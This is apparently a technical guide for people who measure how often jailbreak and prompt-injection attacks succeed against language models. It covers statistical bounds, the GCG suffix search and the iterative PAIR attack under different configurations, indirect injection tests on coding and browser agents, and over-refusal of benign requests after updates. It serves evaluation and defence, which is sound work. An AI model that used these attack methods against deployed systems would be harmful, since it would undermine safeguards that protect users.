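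The uncertainty about the one-try rate lies between the two, depending on how alike the repeats are. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of tries, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two tries of the same prompt. With 300 tries, ten per prompt, the effective number is 300 if ρ is 0, about 55 if it is 0.5, and 30 if it is 1. A scan without successes provides no data for estimating ρ, so it is safest to assume that ρ is 1.

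#### Two published zeros

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, quotes results from a test of Anthropic's coding agent as of July 2026. The testers used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the agent's "auto mode".

If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.4%. Counting the 72 scenarios instead gives 4.1%. Both are good results for an agent, but a company that expects thousands of attacks would plan differently for 4.1% than for 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved the problem, and suggests an attack through a malicious third-party software package. Neither bound would apply to such an attack if the 72 scenarios included nothing like it.

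The other zero is for agents that use a browser. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 had a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Counting each scenario as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%.

Anthropic's system card also gives rates without safeguards, including 3.70% for Opus 5 with extended thinking and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The 0.93% can't be a share of 129 scenarios, since one scenario would be 0.78% and two would be 1.55%. Anthropic presumably counted attempts, with several per scenario. A reader who wants an upper bound on the 0% should still base it on the 129 scenarios, however many attempts there were.

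#### Resampling by prompt

When some attacks succeed, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, a method that statisticians call the cluster bootstrap. For 30 prompts with ten tries each, it works as follows:

1. Keep each prompt's ten results together.
2. Draw 30 prompts at random from the 30, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear two or three times and others not at all.
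3. Calculate the success rate over all the results that belong to the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the calculated rates.

Suppose nine of the 30 prompts worked on all ten tries and the other 21 never worked. The success rate is 90 of 300, or 30%. Treating the tries as independent gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 35%. Resampling by prompt gives about 13% to 47%, because the scan tested only 30 different prompts. Resampling by prompt also works for the at-least-once rate, if step 3 calculates that instead.

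The method needs a reasonable number of prompts that represent the attacks the reader cares about. It also fails when no attack succeeds, because every resample then has a success rate of zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In that case, the tester should use the upper bound instead, with the number of prompts as n.

Different prompts may still be too similar to count separately. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a bigger collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Failed attacks can be repetitive too. If 30 failed prompts are rewordings of three jailbreaks, it is safest to count them as three, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 63%. The tester should then resample whole jailbreaks rather than individual prompts, although three are too few for the interval to mean much.

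Trying 300 prompts once each is therefore a better way to measure the one-try rate than trying 30 prompts ten times each, if the tester can find 300 distinct prompts. Measuring the at-least-once rate still requires repeats, which add to the cost of the scan.

### Small test sets

According to Beyer and colleagues, the common public collections of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 prompts each, and researchers often use just part of a collection. Published evaluations have used as few as 40 prompts.

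If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the true success rate. With 20 successes in 40 prompts, the observed rate is also 50%, but the interval widens to about 34% to 66%. These intervals assume each prompt is an independent draw from the kind of request the reader cares about. The real uncertainty is larger, because the model's answers vary and users may send requests unlike those in the collection.

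Such intervals matter most when comparing two systems. Suppose attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts against one system and 90 of 150 against another, a difference of ten points. If each system faced its own set of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the systems could be equally robust. Using the same prompts for both usually narrows the interval, because the tester can compare the results prompt by prompt and resample the differences.

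Some researchers shrink a benchmark by keeping only the harder prompts, and others by removing prompts they consider badly written. They often don't say which prompts remain, so two studies that name the same benchmark may report attack success rates for different prompts. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new benchmark come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They acknowledge the risk that people will come to accept results on the subset as sufficient.

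### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a scan

A 1% bound is of limited use to a developer whose model answers millions of requests a day. Testing at that scale is impractical, so some researchers try to estimate the risk from a much smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by measuring how close each query comes to succeeding.

An ordinary scan records only whether a query worked. Jones and colleagues estimate each query's p, which they call the elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one specific harmful answer. A query that fails once may have a p of one in a million or one in 50, and knowing which helps a lot in predicting what will happen as the number of queries grows.

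The method uses the queries with the highest p to forecast the maximum p in a larger set. It relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. If the pattern holds, −log(p) for the query with the highest p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose a tester measures the success rate, p, of each of 1,000 queries. The tenth best works 0.1% of the time and the best works 1% of the time. The tenth best stands for the top query in 100, and the best stands for the top query in 1,000. In base ten, −log(p) is 3 for the tenth best and 2 for the best, so it falls by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, −log(p) will be about 1.33 for the best of 10,000 queries and 0.89 for the best of 100,000, which correspond to success rates of about 5% and 13%. The real method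 fits a line through the ten best queries instead of using two.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one success when the model answers each query once. This chance equals one minus the product of all the (1 − p) values, which is the at-least-once formula with a different p for each query. It can be high even if no single query works reliably. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is above 99%.

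#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the actual values. The targets were two Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before safety training.

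When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method still did better than a simpler one that assumed a bell curve for the transformed probabilities. Its forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

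These tests used the probability of one specific answer, which is quick to calculate but leaves out all other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more full answers per query and counted how many contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts' average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the best query would work in more than half of its tries. But a refusal that mentioned the keyword would have counted as a success.

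#### What the forecasts assume

The forecast is reliable only if the highest values follow the assumed pattern and the sample is large enough to show it. Because the forecast depends on only ten queries, a different sample from the same source can give a noticeably different answer. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

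The tester also needs some queries with a measurable p. When fewer than ten queries for a substance had worked in 100 tries, the researchers increased the number of tries to 500. If every query in a scan fails every time, the tester can't fit a line and has only the upper bound, unless he can read the model's probabilities directly.

Most importantly, the forecast holds only if future queries come from the same source as the sample. That may be roughly true of ordinary users, whose past requests a developer can collect and test, but the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites his prompts after each refusal.

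## One attack run under six configurations

Two scans with the same attack, prompts and number of tries can still produce different success rates if the testers set them up differently. Beyer and colleagues measured this effect by running one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, under six slightly different configurations.

The attack was GCG, which adds an odd-looking string to the request. At each step, it tries 512 changes to the string and keeps the one that makes the target phrase, such as "Sure, here", most likely. The researchers ran it for 250 steps on each of 100 requests from HarmBench. They counted an attack as successful if the prompt from any step worked.

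| Chat template | Token filter | Numerical precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face's | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | The usual one (nanoGCG) | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system prompt | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

According to the paper, each row is a genuine attempt at a correct setup. A reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

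### What changed in each row

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chat template adds markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the answer begin. Models are trained on a particular layout, so a different one can change their answers. Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run open models, supplies a default template for Llama, and Meta recommends another. The attack succeeded on eight more requests with the default template than with Meta's.

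GCG works directly with tokens, and the token filter removes sequences that nobody could produce by typing. The filter in nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack, converts the added tokens to text and back to check that they stay the same. This misses cases where the end of the added string would merge with the text after it. The stricter filter catches these cases, but the attack success rate fell by only one request. The rate was four points lower when non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters, were allowed, even though they give the attack more options.

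Precision is the number of bits used to store each of the model's numbers. Rounding them to 8 bits saves memory and slightly changes the model. Compared with the same setup at 16 bits, the 8-bit model's attack success rate is six points lower. The paper mentions a 14-point drop, but that compares the 8-bit model with the Hugging Face row, which also has a different template. The rounded model may be harder to attack, or the rounding may make GCG's search less effective.

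Leaving out the system prompt had by far the largest effect, lowering the success rate from 77% to 47%. One might expect a rise instead, since many system prompts contain safety rules, and Beyer and colleagues don't explain the drop. A tester who forgot the system prompt would have concluded that the model resists more than half of the requests.

With 100 requests per row, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. GCG also chooses its changes partly at random, so rerunning the same setup would probably give a slightly different rate. The 30-point gap is too large to be explained by either.

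### An invisible space

In a second experiment, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2, which begins every answer with a token for a blank space. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, doesn't add this space to the attack's target phrase, so the tester has to insert it by hand. Without it, GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model skip the space and start with "Sure", which is much harder because the model almost always produces the space first.

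The attack succeeded on 91% of 100 requests with the space in place and on 63% without it. The paper reports this as a 28% reduction, meaning 28 percentage points.

The mistake causes no error message, and GCG still receives a valid target phrase, makes progress towards it and succeeds on most requests. The transcripts look normal because the software usually drops the space when it converts the answer to text. Even the sanity tests of 2019 might not catch the mistake, since the flawed attack still does better with more steps. The only symptom is a lower success rate, which a more robust model would also produce.

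If a tester inserts the space for one model and forgets it for another, the second model will look safer. Beyer and colleagues advise comparing the model's output with the target phrase token by token.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Researchers use these three words inconsistently. Here, repeating means running the same code again with the same settings and target. This shows how much the result varies by chance, but it can't reveal the missing space, which would be missing from every run.

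Reproducing a scan means that someone else rebuilds it from its published description, which can expose settings that the description left out. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns papers about attacks into working code. For the six attacks that fell furthest short of their published success rates, the first versions scored an average of 16.2 points too low. After a second pass over the details, the average shortfall was 7.6 points. Small mismatches in the wording of prompts, the order of operations or the rules for retrying were enough to weaken an attack. Some of the improvement may be luck, because results chosen for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time.

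Replicating means testing the same claim with a different tool. If two scanners with separate code and judges both find that a model resists a type of attack, the result is less likely to come from a bug in one of them. But different tools can share a fault. Beyer and colleagues found that both nanoGCG and HarmBench's software often let through attacks that no user could type.

When a second team gets a different result, the cause is often unclear. The original claim may be wrong, the methods may differ, or the target may have changed (Ristea and Mavroudis, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026).

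### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the variation to how busy the server is:

1. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service.
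2. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, because the fastest method depends on the size.
3. Computers round their results, so the order matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.
4. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

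The researchers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower in a test on a smaller model, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests.

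Setting a random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, doesn't solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of words but not numerical differences, which need a separate fix.

#### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether such variation affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0.

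Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels to the answers for nine of them. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 label changes at that temperature. Any tester can check for this by sending the same saved response to the judge several times.

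The variation at temperature zero has little effect on an overall success rate. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all five answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The variation matters more when comparing two scans prompt by prompt. If the model answers a few requests today that it refused last month, an update hasn't necessarily weakened it.

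### Changed models, filters and scanners

A provider can also replace the target without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed across ten documented releases in 19 months. Providers can also change system prompts and filters under the same name. Filters can differ between hosts too. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't, so the same attacks on the same OpenAI model may succeed less often on Azure.

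Seven of the nine providers in the study publish numerical safety results. None of them gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one the provider tested.

A dated model name is more reliable than a general one, but the configuration behind it can still change. Some of OpenAI's responses include a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The number of different fingerprints per name ranged from 37, for a dated version of GPT-4o, to 223. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, so many of these changes may have had no noticeable effect on the answers.

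Sometimes the behaviour clearly does change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares GPT-5's results on the same test of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations, run shortly after the model's launch in August 2025 and again in early October. The results were completely reversed, even though both runs used the same model name. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes a fault in the test a less likely explanation.

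*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that an update can also make a model refuse requests it used to accept. A lower attack success rate after such an update may reflect real protection, but the tester should rerun the benign twins to see whether the model now refuses those too.

The scanner may have changed too. A new version can bring different prompts, a different judge or a shorter limit on answers, which can cut an answer off before the harmful part. It can also update the reference models, but that affects only relative scores. To check whether a new judge changed the score, the tester can run it on saved responses from the old scan and compare its verdicts with the old ones.

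### What to record

Anyone rerunning a scan needs to know every setting that could affect the result. This invented record is for a customer-service chatbot hosted on the company's own server.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 16-bit, with a checksum of the model file |
| Text around the prompt | Full system prompt and chat template attached |
| Filters and tools | Input filter version 1.3 switched on, no tools |
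| Answer settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 1,024 tokens, seeds 1 to 10 |
| Scanner | Name, exact version and every changed setting |
| Attacks | File of 300 prompts attached, ten tries each, one retry after a timeout |
| Judge | Model and version, temperature zero, instructions attached |
| Hardware and software | Type of graphics card, batch size, version of each library |
| Date | 3 October 2026, 09:00 to 14:00 UTC |
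| Positive control | 51 successes in 100 attempts, 50 expected |
| Raw results | Every prompt, response, verdict and error |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does. The record should list the actual settings rather than just "default settings", because defaults change between versions. It should also list what was absent. Larsen lists his software versions, graphics card and batch size, and states that he used no system prompt. Without that statement, a reader couldn't tell whether he used no system prompt or forgot to mention one.

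For a hosted model, the tester should record the name he requested, the name the service returned and the company that hosts it. He often can't find out the precision at which the model runs. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Together AI publishes it for the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq doesn't. Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a later tester can confirm he is using the same one. Even with a complete record, a second team may not have permission to rerun the scan, because six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

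### Rerunning a positive control

Suppose a tester scans a hosted model in March, and 36 of 300 attempts succeed. He also scans a positive control, an open model saved on his own computer, and 50 of 100 attempts succeed. In September he runs both scans again. The control's file hasn't changed, so a large change in its result suggests that something in the scan changed.

| Control in September | Target in September | Likely explanation |
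|---|---|---|
| 49 of 100 | 35 of 300 | Nothing important has changed |
| 49 of 100 | 9 of 300 | The target has changed, or attacks no longer reach it properly |
| 20 of 100 | 9 of 300 | The scan has become weaker, and the target may have changed too |
| 20 of 100 | 35 of 300 | The scan has become weaker, and the target may have become easier to attack |

The control tests only the parts of the scan that it shares with the target. If an update to the scanner removed the space from Llama 2's target phrases, a control model that doesn't need the space would score the same as before. So a control from the target's model family is better. Even that control won't reveal that the hosting company has blocked the scanner's account, so the tester should also check the logs for errors.

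*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check some hosted targets directly for changes. The method sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate, it repeats the request several times and tests whether the averages have shifted since the last check. It can detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

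The researchers monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among the 14 services run by Fireworks. The method needs a service that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. It also can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the hardware, and it would probably miss a new filter that isn't triggered by the letter "x".

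### Whether a fixed setup hides weaknesses

A fixed setup makes scans comparable, but an attacker doesn't have to use it. Beyer and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing only at temperature zero, because a model that looks robust at that setting may still give harmful answers in ordinary use. Their six configurations show a similar problem. If they had counted a request as a success when the attack worked in any configuration, the success rate would have been at least 85%, whereas a tester who used only the configuration without a system prompt would have reported 47%.

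Which variations matter depends on what the attacker controls. Anyone who downloads Llama can change its template, precision and system prompt. A customer of a hosted chatbot usually can't change any of them, but can resend the same request when the server is busier.

No single temperature is the hardest test either. In Larsen's study, labels changed more often at temperature 1.0 than at zero, but the share of fully compliant answers was lowest at 1.0, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

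A tester can keep one setup fixed to compare scans over time and vary the setup in a separate search for weaknesses. For that search, the tester should report the attack success rate for each setup as well as the combined rate, because false alarms add up across setups. The tester should also keep a run record for each successful attack, because without it the developer may be unable to reproduce the attack and fix the weakness.

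## What a validated scan costs

Repeat runs, controls and hand-labelling add to the cost of a scan. With a fixed list of prompts and a mid-priced model, people's time can cost nearly as much as the computing. Agents and attacks that search for new prompts cost far more to run.

### One scan in full

Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output (the text a model writes) than for input (the text it reads). The garak test suite that Brokman and colleagues ran in 2024 had 3,947 prompts. With five responses to each prompt and 500 tokens per response, one scan produces about 9.9 million output tokens. Scanning three targets three times each produces about 89 million.

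OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, the middle of its three GPT-6 models by price. The table uses these prices for both the target and a model judge. The other figures are assumptions. An attack prompt has 300 tokens, and the judge reads 1,200 tokens per response (its instructions, the prompt and the response) and writes 50. A person paid $50 an hour labels 500 responses per target, at one minute each.

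| | One scan | Three targets, three scans each |
|---|---|---|
| Target's responses | $99 | $888 |
| Attack prompts | $12 | $107 |
| Judge's reading | $47 | $426 |
| Judge's verdicts | $10 | $89 |
| Labelling | $417 | $1,250 |
| Total | about $580 | about $2,760 |

The tester can reuse a judge's error rates across scans of the same target if nothing else has changed, so the amount of labelling depends on the number of targets rather than the number of scans.

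The cost depends heavily on the target model. Per token, GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as Sol, and GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol. With Sol still as the judge, the nine scans would cost about $6,700 for Astra and $1,800 for Luna. A model that reasons before it answers can also write far more than 500 tokens, and providers usually charge for the reasoning.

A default garak run can now take 80,000 or more requests, about four times as many as in the table, according to garak's guide to faster runs. If each request produces one response, computing for 80,000 requests costs $680 per scan, or $6,120 for nine scans.

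This is still not garak's most thorough setting. According to garak's configuration guide, each probe uses only its main detector by default, and probes that can adjust their own size have a soft limit of 256 prompts. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, which describes the settings for the company's garak-based auditing tool, also lists a "lite" option that is on by default and leaves out the slower probes.

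Discounts can lower the bill. Anthropic halves the price of input and output for requests sent through its Batch API, which returns the answers later. This suits a fixed list of prompts but would be slow for an attacking model that needs each reply before it can write the next prompt. Providers also charge less for input they have recently processed and stored, such as a long system prompt that every attack shares. Anthropic charges 2.5% to 10% of the normal price for such input, depending on the model, and this discount combines with the batch discount.

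#### Waiting for answers

Time can be a tighter limit than money. If a target takes five seconds to answer, 80,000 requests sent one after another take about 4.6 days. Sending 32 at a time, as garak's guide recommends for hosted models, reduces that to about three and a half hours. By default, garak sends requests one at a time, and according to its guide, such runs often take days and sometimes weeks.

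Providers limit how many requests a customer may send. 0DIN, which offers a scanner built on garak, recommends five to ten parallel attempts for OpenAI's models and three to five for Anthropic's. With four parallel attempts, the same scan takes about 28 hours, and nine scans in a row take more than ten days. garak retries requests that time out, so exceeding the limit mostly wastes time.

garak also finishes one probe before it starts the next. A tester can get round this by running each probe as a separate job and merging the reports with a tool that garak supplies. If all the jobs share one account, however, the provider's limit still applies to the total.

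### Attacks that search and targets that act

Some attacks require much more computation for each goal. Beyer and colleagues count forward passes to compare GCG with PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply. A model makes one forward pass for each token it writes. GCG also uses backward passes, which calculate the gradients it follows.

| Attack on one goal | Work | Forward passes |
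|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Five responses of 500 tokens | 2,500 |
| PAIR | Up to 60 responses each from attacker, target and judge | Up to 60,000, plus judging |
| GCG | 500 steps with 512 candidates each | 256,000, plus 500 backward passes |

These counts are only a rough guide to compute, because a GCG pass processes a whole candidate prompt, while a model generating a response can reuse most of its earlier computation for each new token.

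At Sol's prices, 60 rounds of PAIR would cost at least 80 cents per goal, compared with about four cents for five judged responses to a fixed prompt. GCG needs the model's gradients, so a tester can't run it directly on a hosted model like Sol and has to use an open model, usually on rented graphics cards.

A tester can use fewer steps than the default. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG gets much of its success early, so running it to the end makes it look less efficient than it is. In their own experiments, they ran GCG for 250 steps, half the default, and PAIR with 25 attempts instead of 60. The name of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how many steps or attempts a scan used. The researchers want comparisons to hold either the budget or the success rate fixed, and suggest stating the budget in queries, computing time or money.

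#### Agents

An agent calls the model at every step and usually resends the whole history. Suppose it starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and the task takes 20 steps. The first call sends 5,000 tokens and the last sends 43,000, for a total of 480,000 across all 20 calls. If the agent writes 200 tokens per step, one run on Sol costs $1.00, about 180 times as much as a single chatbot answer.

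Most of that input is repeated, so storing it cuts the cost a lot. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store Sol's input and $0.20 per million to read it again. If all the repeated input qualifies for the $0.20 rate, the run costs about 24 cents.

A task's cost grows faster than its number of steps. Without stored input, doubling the steps from 20 to 40 raises the cost from $1.00 to $3.60. A low step limit saves money but may cut attacks short.

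Each run also needs a fresh copy of the website or files that the agent works on, and the benign twins roughly double the number of runs. Four attacks with 50 attempts each, plus their twins, would cost $400 at the undiscounted price, not counting the judge or any labelling.

### The order of spending

The cheapest checks should come first, because a fault that they expose may make the full scan worthless. Suppose a tester plans nine scans of 80,000 requests each, on three chatbots that run on Sol. The computing costs $6,120 and the labelling $1,250, for a total of $7,370. Before that, he makes three checks:

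| Check | What the tester does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Runs it on 200 stored responses and labels them by hand | $167 |
| Positive control | Makes 100 attempts on a target with a known success rate and reads the results | $84 |
| Exposure and ability | Runs 20 attacks and 20 benign twins on each target and reads the logs | $101 |

The checks cost about $350, or 5% of the full plan, and nearly all of that pays for seven hours of reading.

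The judge comes first because the tester can't interpret the positive control without it. If the control shows five successes instead of the expected 50, the tester needs to know whether the attacks failed or the judge missed successful ones. Exposure and ability come next because they vary between targets, so a scan that works on the control can still fail to reach a particular product.

Suppose the control shows only five successes. The tester has spent about $250 and can stop to find the fault. If he had started with the full scan, he would have spent $7,370 on results he couldn't use, and would have to spend it again after the repair. Assuming the checks catch the fault, a 20% chance of one means they avoid $1,474 in repeat scanning on average, about four times what they cost. They pay for themselves if the chance is above roughly 5%.

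A faulty judge discovered late is less expensive to fix than attacks that never reached the target, which leave no responses to rescore. If the tester saved every response, a new judge could score all 720,000 for about $2,100, and the human labels would still be valid.

This calculation understates the value of the checks, because a tester who skips them may never notice the fault. He would then report a low attack success rate and have no reason to pay for a second scan.

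### Dividing a fixed budget

After the checks, the tester can spend the remaining money on more prompts, more tries per prompt or more targets. Suppose he can afford 3,000 responses from one target. The table assumes a one-try success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between tries of the same prompt, and uses the formula for the effective number of trials.

| Prompts | Tries each | Effective trials | 95% margin for the one-try rate |
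|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | ±1.1 points |
| 600 | 5 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 60 | 50 | 118 | ±5.4 points |

Single tries give the smallest margin, but 3,000 good prompts may be expensive, because someone has to write them and check that they differ from one another. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of tries that gives the smallest margin for a given budget:

tries per prompt = √[(cost of a new prompt / cost of a try) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

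Suppose a new prompt costs 50 cents, a judged response costs 0.85 cents, and ρ, the correlation between tries of the same prompt, is 0.5. The best number of tries per prompt is then about eight. If each try is instead an agent run that costs $1.00, the formula gives 0.7, so the tester should try each prompt once and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts.

The tester usually has to guess ρ until he has some results. A small pilot with two to five tries per prompt gives a rough estimate. By default, garak generates five responses per prompt, and its guide advises against going below two because a single response can miss behaviour that appears only occasionally.

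The formula applies only to the one-try rate. Measuring an at-least-once rate for 50 tries still takes up to 50 tries per goal, so the same budget covers fewer goals.

garak calculates confidence intervals only for samples of at least 30. With five responses per prompt, 30 responses could come from just six prompts, so the tester should count the prompts too before relying on the interval.

#### More targets

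Splitting 3,000 single-try prompts equally among three targets leaves 1,000 for each, and each target's margin of error grows from 1.1 to 1.9 points. An equal split is close to the best choice for comparing similar targets that have the same price per response.

A positive control needs fewer attempts, because 100 are enough to reveal a large fault in the scan. Another 900 would add little, and the tester could spend the same money on a whole type of attack they had left out.

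### When a scan may stop early

Whether stopping early distorts the result depends on what the tester wants to report and why he stops.

A tester who only wants to know whether an attack can succeed can stop at the first confirmed success. But dividing one by the number of attempts would then overestimate the success rate. For an attack that works 10% of the time, the estimate averages about 26%, because early successes produce very high rates. If the tester plans instead to stop at the tenth success, dividing nine by one less than the number of attempts removes the bias.

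If a scan measures the share of goals met at least once, the tester can stop trying each goal as soon as it is met, since further attempts can't change the result. Suppose half of 100 goals succeed on the first try and the other half never do. With up to 50 tries per goal, stopping after each success cuts the number of attempts from 5,000 to 2,550.

However, pooling those attempts would understate the one-try rate, because the hard goals received 50 times as many attempts as the easy ones. The pooled rate is 50 successes in 2,550 attempts, or 2%, while the true one-try rate is 50%. Counting only the first attempt at each goal gives the correct rate.

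Stopping because the results look good is more dangerous. Suppose a tester plans 300 independent attempts but stops after 50 if none has succeeded. If the true success rate is 3%, he will stop early in about 22% of scans and measure a success rate of zero each time. If he stops early, he should report the number of attempts and the upper bound for 50 failures, which is 5.8%.

A tester can safely stop a scan early for reasons unrelated to the target's responses, such as a fixed spending limit or a broken control. But the attacks should run in random order, so that the completed ones represent the whole set. Garak instead finishes each probe before starting the next, so a run that stops halfway may have skipped some types of attack entirely. A tester who expects to run out of money should lower the number of prompts per probe before starting.

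### What cheaper substitutes miss

#### Subsets

When an attack involves a search, running it takes more compute than any other part of the scan. GCG at its usual settings needs about 102 million forward passes for HarmBench's 400 prompts, but only 12.8 million for 50 of them.

Beyer and colleagues accept that a small set can be enough when the effect is large, citing a study that used 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model could reach very high success rates. They also cite a finding that 100 carefully chosen questions predict a model's score on an exam of more than 15,000. Those questions tested knowledge, so the result may not carry over to attacks, where the tester is often looking for an unusual weakness. If 1% of garak's 3,947 prompts in the 2024 comparison worked on some target, a random sample of 100 would contain no successful prompts about 37% of the time.

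Using a subset of prompts can also shift work to other teams. If every team chooses its own subset, the next team has to rerun the older defences on its own prompts before it can compare them fairly.

Beyer and colleagues propose a small fixed subset of each benchmark, which they call a development split. Using it and keeping the full set for headline claims would avoid much of this rework. The benchmark's documentation would state which claims each set can support, and reviewers would insist on full results for the important claims.

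The split is a poor basis for a final claim partly because developers will have tuned their defences on it. A team that tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 50 prompts and keeps the best will probably have chosen one that suits those prompts unusually well.

#### Small judges

In the worked scan, replacing Sol with Luna as the judge would lower the judging cost from about $57 to $3 per scan. The saving hardly matters with GCG, because the attack needs much more computing than the judge.

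Beyer and colleagues compared two judges, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The smaller judge is also the stricter one, so we can't attribute the gap between their results to size. A small judge may well be good enough, but its error rates need to be measured on the attack and target in question. One compromise is to have the small judge score everything and use the money saved to pay people to read a random sample of its verdicts.

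#### Reading the model's internal activity

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, try to rank models by safety without having them write any answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model ready-made conversations. Some are harmless, some are jailbreaks, some repeat the harmful request openly, and some are copies of the jailbreaks in which the assistant refuses.
2. Record the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, just before each reply.
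3. Find the region that the activations occupy in harmless conversations, and measure how sharply each of the other conversations turns away from it.
4. Give the model a higher score if its activations in jailbreaks differ clearly from those in harmless conversations, and stay distinct from those in the refusals to the end.

The paper reports tests of more than 40 models, which produced rankings similar to those from ordinary red teaming while using less than 1% of the tokens and running time. The token figure understates the work involved, because it counts each forward pass as one token, although the model has to read the whole conversation, and it leaves out writing the attacks. The scan still saves a lot of computing because it runs without an attacking model, a judge or written answers.

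The ranking of models depends on which jailbreaks the tester uses. Lin and colleagues compared rankings from four jailbreak collections and found an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.54. On average, two collections put about 77% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The paper's own results also include clear exceptions. Llama 3 8B Instruct has one of the highest safety scores in the table of ordinary tests, but both measures that make up its N-GLARE score are among the lowest.

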